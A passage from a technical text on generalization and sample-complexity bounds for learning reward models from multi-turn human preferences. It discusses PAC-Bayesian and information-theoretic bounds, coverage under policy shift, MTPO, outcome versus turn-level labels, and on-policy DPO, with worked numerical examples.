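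That conclusion is doubtful because the divergence in the theorem is a sum over all training comparisons, so it grows with the dataset. If each comparison contributes half a nat on average, the margin is about 0.5 for any number of comparisons. The theorem also has no term for the weights of the networks that infer the random quantities and compute the reward, although training fits these weights to the same data.

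### Measuring information instead of choosing a prior

Information-theoretic bounds avoid the need to choose a prior by measuring how much information a trained model contains about its training data. In the usual construction for independent data, observations are drawn in pairs, and a fair coin decides which one in each pair is used for training. The more accurately someone can identify the training observations from the model's losses, the larger the gap between its loss on training data and its loss on unseen data can be.

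Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, show that this argument fails when the learner's predictions influence later labels. Changing an early coin would then require different later data, which is the problem that also defeats symmetrization. Their solution is to draw each pair of twins only after the history up to that turn is known. With $I_t$ for the information that the model's loss after turn $t$ reveals about that turn's coin, they prove that the expected gap is at most

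$$\frac2N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sqrt{2I_t}.$$

For a gap of 0.1 over 10,000 turns, $I_t$ can be 0.00125 nats at each turn, or 12.5 nats in total. The bound suits a model that learns a little from each comparison, and allows retraining at every turn. Futami and Fujisawa also prove a version with a faster rate under a condition on the variance, in which the information term is not under a square root.

The guarantee holds on average over the datasets that might have occurred, so it gives no confidence level for the developer's own dataset. It also averages the losses of the successive models, each tested on the unused twin from its own turn, so a developer who plans to deploy only the final model needs a further argument to bound that model's loss.

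### What the prior may use, and what the bound leaves out

If the prior $P$ depended on the labels used in the bound, the bound would be meaningless, because $Q$ could equal $P$ and the divergence would be zero. Because conversation data is ordered, the developer can still use the earlier part to choose the prior. The developer can train a first model on the first 5,000 comparisons, centre the prior on it, and apply the bound to the remaining 5,000. The exponential product then starts at comparison 5,001, when the prior is already part of the history, so the argument holds even if the developer retrained the model between the two halves. If this reduces the divergence from 500 to 100, the margin falls from 0.16 to 0.10. The developer can't train the prior on later turns and apply the bound to earlier ones, because the earlier turns shaped the later text and the prior may therefore contain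 information about them.

Testing on held-out data can give a tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayesian bound. If the developer finishes training before the last 100 conversations and tests on those, the bound has no divergence term. The error rate on their 1,000 turns is within 0.039 of the conditional risk, with 95% confidence. If those conversations are independent of one another and of the training data, the error rate is also within 0.12 of the expected error in new conversations. Both margins are much smaller than the corresponding PAC-Bayesian margins of 0.16 and 0.50 at a divergence of 500, although the PAC-Bayesian bounds for the full dataset let every label contribute to training. A PAC-Bayesian bound is more useful for explaining why a method generalizes, or for showing how much a simpler model would gain, than for certifying a particular reward model.

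The bound applies to a random draw from $Q$ or to a compressed version of a model, and the deployed model may be neither. For linear rewards and the logistic loss, the model with the average weights has a loss no higher than the average loss of a draw from $Q$, because the loss is convex in the weights. Large networks lack this guarantee because their loss is generally not convex in the weights.

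These refinements do not change what the conditional risk measures. Suppose that 20 raters give 500 labels each, and that 13 of them happen to like concise replies while 7 like detailed ones. As in the earlier example, raters follow their taste 80% of the time, and the population is evenly split. A model that always predicts the concise reply is wrong on about 41% of these comparisons. Its conditional risk is also about 41%, since each rater's taste can soon be inferred from the history. The martingale margin for this fixed model is only 0.012, but its error rate on new raters would be 50%, and collecting more labels from the same 20 people would not help detect the difference.

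## From recorded conversations to new ones

A martingale bound applies only to the contexts that raters saw, or at most to the next turn of their conversations. But developers fit a reward function to change the model, and the changed model will have different conversations. A reward function that is accurate on the recorded conversations can be badly wrong on the new ones. How wrong it can be depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded conversations represent the new ones.

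### Why coverage worsens with every turn

Suppose that the policy $\pi_0$, which collects the data, writes one reply per turn, and that users respond to a given context in the same way whichever policy they are talking to. For a single turn, the coverage coefficient of a new policy $\pi$ is the largest density ratio

$$\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

It is 2 if the new policy at most doubles the probability of any reply. For a whole conversation $\tau$, the probabilities of the users' messages are the same under both policies and cancel, so the ratio is the product over the turns:

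$$\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_0}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x_t)}.$$

Suppose the old model gives a concise or a detailed reply with equal probability at every turn, and the new model always gives a detailed one. The new model is then twice as likely as the old one to give a detailed reply at each turn, and over ten turns these ratios multiply to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. All of the new model's conversations contain only detailed replies, but only about one of the 1,000 recorded conversations is expected to.

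The expected value of any non-negative error under the new policy is at most the coverage coefficient times its expected value under the old policy. With a million models, the likelihood argument limited the average squared Hellinger distance to 0.0017 on the recorded comparisons. Even if the same limit held for new conversations with the old policy, multiplying it by the coverage coefficient of 1,024 would give a bound of 1.7, which is uninformative because the squared distance cannot exceed 1.

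This is the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the conversations that the new policy produces. A simple reward function is less prone to such errors. If its features describe only the current reply, it can learn about detailed replies from about half of the 10,000 recorded turns.

### How the chosen-response rule skews the contexts

Recorded contexts would differ from real ones even if the developer never changed the model. During collection, the rater chooses between two responses and the conversation continues from the chosen one, whereas a deployed model writes only one response. Suppose half of all candidate responses are vague, half are precise, and a precise response has a reward 2 higher than a vague one. Raters then choose the vague response in 12% of the pairs that contain one of each. Both candidates are vague in a quarter of all pairs, so the conversation continues from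 a vague response at 31% of turns during collection, compared with 50% after deployment.

The difference between recorded and deployed conversations grows with every turn. The first three replies are all vague in 12.5% of deployed conversations but 3% of recorded ones, and nine vague replies in a row are 75 times rarer in the recorded data. As a result, the reward model gets few examples of how to recover when a conversation has gone badly. The skew ran the other way in Anthropic's data, where workers testing for harm kept choosing the worse response. A developer could remove the skew by continuing from a randomly chosen candidate reply, but people would get worse replies.

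*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well preference prediction carries over to later turns. Its conversations mix text and images, and AI agents wrote both the questions and the answers. Human annotators rated single turns on four criteria and whole conversations on five, producing 32,459 annotations. They also selected the branches that became the final conversations, so here too the later contexts follow from replies that people liked.

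Chen, Hong and colleagues trained judge models on the first few turns and tested them on later ones. Accuracy on the later turns improved as they trained on more turns, but the benefit was smaller for test turns further away. They suggest that early turns lose their relevance and that users' preferences change as the conversation develops. The shrinking benefit is consistent with poor coverage, although later turns may also simply be harder to judge.

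### One verdict for ten decisions

Verdicts on pairs of complete conversations avoid the dependence between turns. But each of the 500 verdicts in the running example covers ten decisions in each conversation, so it doesn't show which decisions led to it.

Going from 10,000 labels to 500 can lose less than 95% of the information. Suppose that a conversation's reward is the sum of its turns' rewards, that the two conversations differ at each turn as much as two candidates do, and that these differences are unrelated across turns. The mean square of each feature difference is then ten times as large for a conversation as for a turn. A verdict carries less than ten times the information of a turn label, however, because larger reward differences make verdicts more predictable. If a typical reward difference at one turn is 1, the 500 verdicts carry about as much information about the 50 weights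 as 2,700 turn labels, or roughly five per verdict. They carry less if whole conversations are harder to judge consistently, which seems likely.

Shani and colleagues do not assume that a reward exists. Raters might prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A. The aim is therefore a policy that no other policy beats, after a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), repeatedly compares the current policy with itself. For each possible reply $y$ in a context $x$, a value $Q_k(x,y)$ gives the probability that a conversation continuing from that reply would win against a fresh conversation by the same policy, minus the penalty. The update is

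$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta_k}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta_k}\,e^{\eta_kQ_k(x,y)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\eta_k$ the step size. Because $Q_k$ looks ahead to the end of the conversation, a clarifying question can score well.

Shani and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $k$ updates is at most $32\,T\bar Q^2/(\alpha^2(k+1))$, where $\bar Q$ bounds the values. With ten turns, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\bar Q=1$, the bound falls to one nat after 32,000 updates. The theorem assumes that the values are known exactly, so it doesn't bound the number of verdicts needed. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, use a different update and prove that on the order of $1/\epsilon$ updates are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium. Their result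 doesn't bound the number of verdicts either.

In the main experiment, one model teaches another, and the student has its own learning habits, such as a preference for discussion over lectures. The table shows how often Google's Gemini Ultra preferred a conversation by a variant of MTPO. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences. Each figure is based on 1,000 conversations.

| Opponent | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
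|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 91% | 96% |
| RLHF with turn-level labels | 72% | 95% |
| RLHF with whole-conversation verdicts | 71% | 86% |

With the same RLHF method, whole-conversation verdicts beat turn-level labels in 55% of comparisons for the smaller model and 82% for the larger one.

Another baseline was RLHF trained on labels for each turn, assigned after playing both candidates through to the end of the conversation. The MTPO variant still won 63% of comparisons against this baseline, with a smaller model as judge. One explanation from Shani and colleagues is that such labels depend on how the old policy would continue, so they become outdated as training changes the policy. In a second task, a model sells cars and the reward is the price. When trained on preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2. Reinforcement learning on the actual prices scored 58.4.

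MTPO holds new conversations with a simulated student after every update, so the policy isn't limited to recorded ones. But the preference model that judges them is trained on a fixed set of earlier pairs, so its accuracy still depends on how well those pairs cover the new conversations. AI labels are also an uncertain substitute for human ones. In the tests by Chen, Hong and colleagues, AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and less often on whole conversations. When five leading models of early 2025 compared pairs of whole conversations, they averaged between 51% and 55%, barely above guessing. Those models are now old, and judging images may have made the task harder.

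### From whole conversations to states

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that whole-conversation coverage is sometimes unnecessary, even when there is only one label per conversation. They model the process as a sequence of states $s_t$, in each of which the policy chooses an action, here the reply $y_t$. State-action coverage compares how often the two policies reach each combination:

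$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_t\sup_{s,y}\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,y_t=y)}{\Pr_{\pi_0}(s_t=s,\,y_t=y)}.$$

It is never larger than the whole-conversation coefficient, because each combination adds together all the conversations that pass through it. Let $f(s_t,y_t)$ be the error of a fitted reward at one turn and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors over the conversation. The change-of-measure lemma that Jia and colleagues prove is, apart from constants and logarithms,

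$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\le\;T^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

This is surprising because errors at different turns can cancel. It seems that a small total error on the old conversations could hide large errors at single turns, which a new policy might combine differently. The proof uses the Markov property to rule this out. Once the current state is known, what comes after it doesn't depend on what came before.

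If the total error is small, the errors accumulated before and after any state that the old policy reaches often must each be nearly constant across conversations. If the earlier error varied a lot, later errors could not consistently cancel it, because they don't depend on how the conversation reached that state, and the total would be large in some recorded conversations. States where these partial sums vary more are rare under the old policy, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. Combining the turns adds the factor of $T^3$.

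In a dialogue, the natural state is the entire history, which is how Shani and colleagues define it. At the last turn, the state and the reply together make up the whole conversation, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is as large as the whole-conversation coefficient, which is 1,024 in the example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that add each new token to the context, and point to robotics as an area where their result helps.

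To benefit from the lemma, a developer would need a summary of the history that is short and also drops information about earlier replies. In the example of concise and detailed replies, a summary that records only the last reply gives a coefficient of 4, because a detailed reply follows another one in a quarter of the old conversations. But a summary that counts all the detailed replies so far gives a coefficient of 1,024 at turn 10, even though it is only a single number.

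The record must contain everything that affects the reward, the user's next message and the old model's replies. The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a fitted reward overrates concise replies by 1 at turn 1 and underrates them by 1 at turn 2. It makes the opposite errors for detailed replies. If the old model always repeats the style of its first reply, the two errors cancel in every recorded conversation. But if a new model gives a concise reply and then a detailed one, the errors add up to 2.

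With an empty summary, the coverage coefficient in this example is only 2, since each style appears in half of the conversations at each turn. But the lemma doesn't apply, because the old model's second reply depends on its first. If it did apply, it would imply that the new model's error is zero. Adding the previous style to the summary restores the Markov property, but the coefficient becomes infinite because a concise reply never came before a detailed one. A language model conditions each reply on the entire text, so any summary short enough to help is probably only approximately Markov, a case the lemma doesn't cover.

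The factor of $T^3$ can make the lemma worse than the simple product for short conversations. With ten turns and a coefficient of 2, the lemma multiplies the error by 2,000, compared with 1,024 for the simple product. Ignoring constants, the lemma helps only from 12 turns onwards. At 20 turns, its factor is 16,000, while the simple product's is about a million.

Jia and colleagues also prove a version for preferences between pairs of trajectories, including for DPO. If the total reward of a conversation lies between 0 and $V$, the bound on the error in the reward difference is of order

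$$T^{3/2}\,Ve^{2V}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ independent pairs and a class of size $K$. With ten turns, $V=1$, $C_{\text{sa}}=4$ and a million models, reducing this to 0.1 takes about 370 million pairs at 95% confidence, before constants. If each turn contributes up to 1, then $V=10$ and the factor $Ve^{2V}$ rises from 7 to about 5 billion.

### What the missing turn labels cost

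Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much is lost when each conversation has only one numerical label. The label is a noisy measurement of the total reward, to which each turn contributes between 0 and 1. Their algorithm fits turn-level rewards whose sums match the labels, then improves the policy using deliberately pessimistic estimates of its value. Because of this pessimism, the data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy that training might choose.

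If the classes of reward and value functions are rich enough, the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most order

$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}}{n}},$$

apart from logarithms. With ten turns, $C_{\text{sa}}=4$ and 1,000 conversations, this is 6.3 out of a maximum reward of 10. Reducing it to 1 would take 40,000 conversations.

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $T^2/\sqrt n$ in the worst case. Their hard example has only one state and two actions at each turn, so the difficulty comes entirely from adding the rewards together. The lower bound covers only examples in which $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2, so it confirms the dependence on $T$ and $n$ but doesn't show how the error grows as coverage gets worse, although Ren and Xie describe the two results as matching in every parameter, including coverage.

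The cited lower bound is of order $T^3/\epsilon^2$ conversations when every turn has its own reward label and the permitted shortfall is $\epsilon$. One label per conversation requires $T^4/\epsilon^2$ conversations, which is ten times as many when each has ten turns. If the turn-level bound can be reached, both methods need the same number of labels, and the choice depends on whether conversations or judgements cost more. The upper bound for preferences between trajectories has the same leading rate, with additional constants that depend on the comparison model.

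These results assume that the total reward is a sum. Suppose instead that a conversation succeeds only if every reply is right, as when a user follows a repair guide step by step. If the old model chooses at random between a right and a wrong reply at each turn, one in 1,024 ten-turn conversations succeeds on average. A developer can learn almost nothing from a failure about which reply was wrong. Ren and Xie prove that getting within 1/8 of the best success rate can require at least $2^{T-2}$ conversations, even though $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2. That is 256 conversations for ten turns and 262,144 for 20. With turn-level labels, a developer could learn the right reply at each turn from a few conversations.

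A developer who can hold new conversations is not limited by the old policy's coverage. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) replace that coverage with coverability, the best state-action coverage that any single dataset could give for all the policies under consideration. If the total reward is at most 1 and the function classes have about $d$ parameters, their algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,T^3/\epsilon^2$ conversations, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverability. Using preferences instead of total rewards changes only the constants. To learn which turns matter, the algorithm compares conversations written entirely by a reference policy with conversations in which the new policy writes the first few replies and the reference policy writes the rest.

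The algorithm fits the rewards and the values of future turns together. A straightforward extension of RLHF would fit the reward first and then use it to explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that this can fail permanently, because the policy may keep returning to conversations that contain no information about the reward's mistakes.

They also construct a two-turn task whose reward is a nonlinear function of $d$ features. Turn-level rewards make the task learnable from about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ conversations, but with a single outcome label per conversation, the number required grows exponentially with $d$. Outcome labels can therefore be inefficient even when conversations are short.

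Developers sometimes turn outcomes into turn-level rewards by restarting a conversation from different replies and recording how well each continuation ends. Jia and colleagues prove that this works if the reward for a reply is its advantage, which is the expected outcome after the reply minus the expected outcome before it. Using only the expected outcome after the reply can lead to the wrong policy. For example, suppose a model always answers at once and scores 0.6. If it asked for details, it would use them badly and score only 0.1, although a better second reply would score 1.

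The advantages of asking and then replying well add up to $(0.1-0.6)+(1-0.1)=0.4$, which is the improvement from 0.6 to 1. The advantages of answering at once add up to 0. But the expected outcomes add up to $0.1+1=1.1$ for asking and $0.6+0.6=1.2$ for answering at once, so a policy trained on expected outcomes would never ask.

### Collecting data from the improved policy

Coverage also improves if the developer collects each new batch with the latest policy, as in the on-policy version of DPO that Kim and colleagues analyse. They measure coverage with a coefficient, the smallest $C$ for which no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the target policy as under the current one. If the current policy's weights are within a distance $r$ of the target's, this coefficient is at most $e^{2r}$ and can be much smaller.

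The squared error after each round is proportional to the current coverage coefficient divided by the batch size. Suppose the distance starts at 3.5, which makes the coefficient about 1,100 in the worst case, and the batch is just large enough to bring the distance down to 1. The coefficient is then only 7.4, so the next batch of the same size reduces the distance to 0.08. Two more batches bring it to 0.031. If all four batches had come from the original policy, the distance would be 0.5.

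Kim and colleagues find that reaching an error of $\epsilon$ from an initial distance of at most $R$ can require on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons with offline learning, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$. With $C=1{,}100$, $R=3.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the two requirements are about 110,000 and 3,900. These figures omit the theorem's constants, which multiply the minimum batch size by more than 7 million when there are 50 features. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't help a developer choose a batch size. In their experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed the off-policy version.

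The theorem assumes single-turn prompts, Bradley-Terry labels, and policies of the form $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, where $\theta$ is a vector of weights. It also assumes that the target policy has this form and that the features $\phi$ vary in every direction under that policy. The analysis does not account for the fact that, in a conversation, changing the policy changes the later prompts as well as the replies.

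Frequent retraining should still help with conversations, because small updates keep the product of the ratios small. If an update raises the probability of any reply by at most 10%, the whole-conversation coefficient for ten turns is at most $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$. This bound assumes, however, that the recorded conversations continue from ordinary samples of the current policy. If they continue from the response the rater prefers, even a batch collected with the latest model underrepresents conversations in which that model has already given several poor replies.
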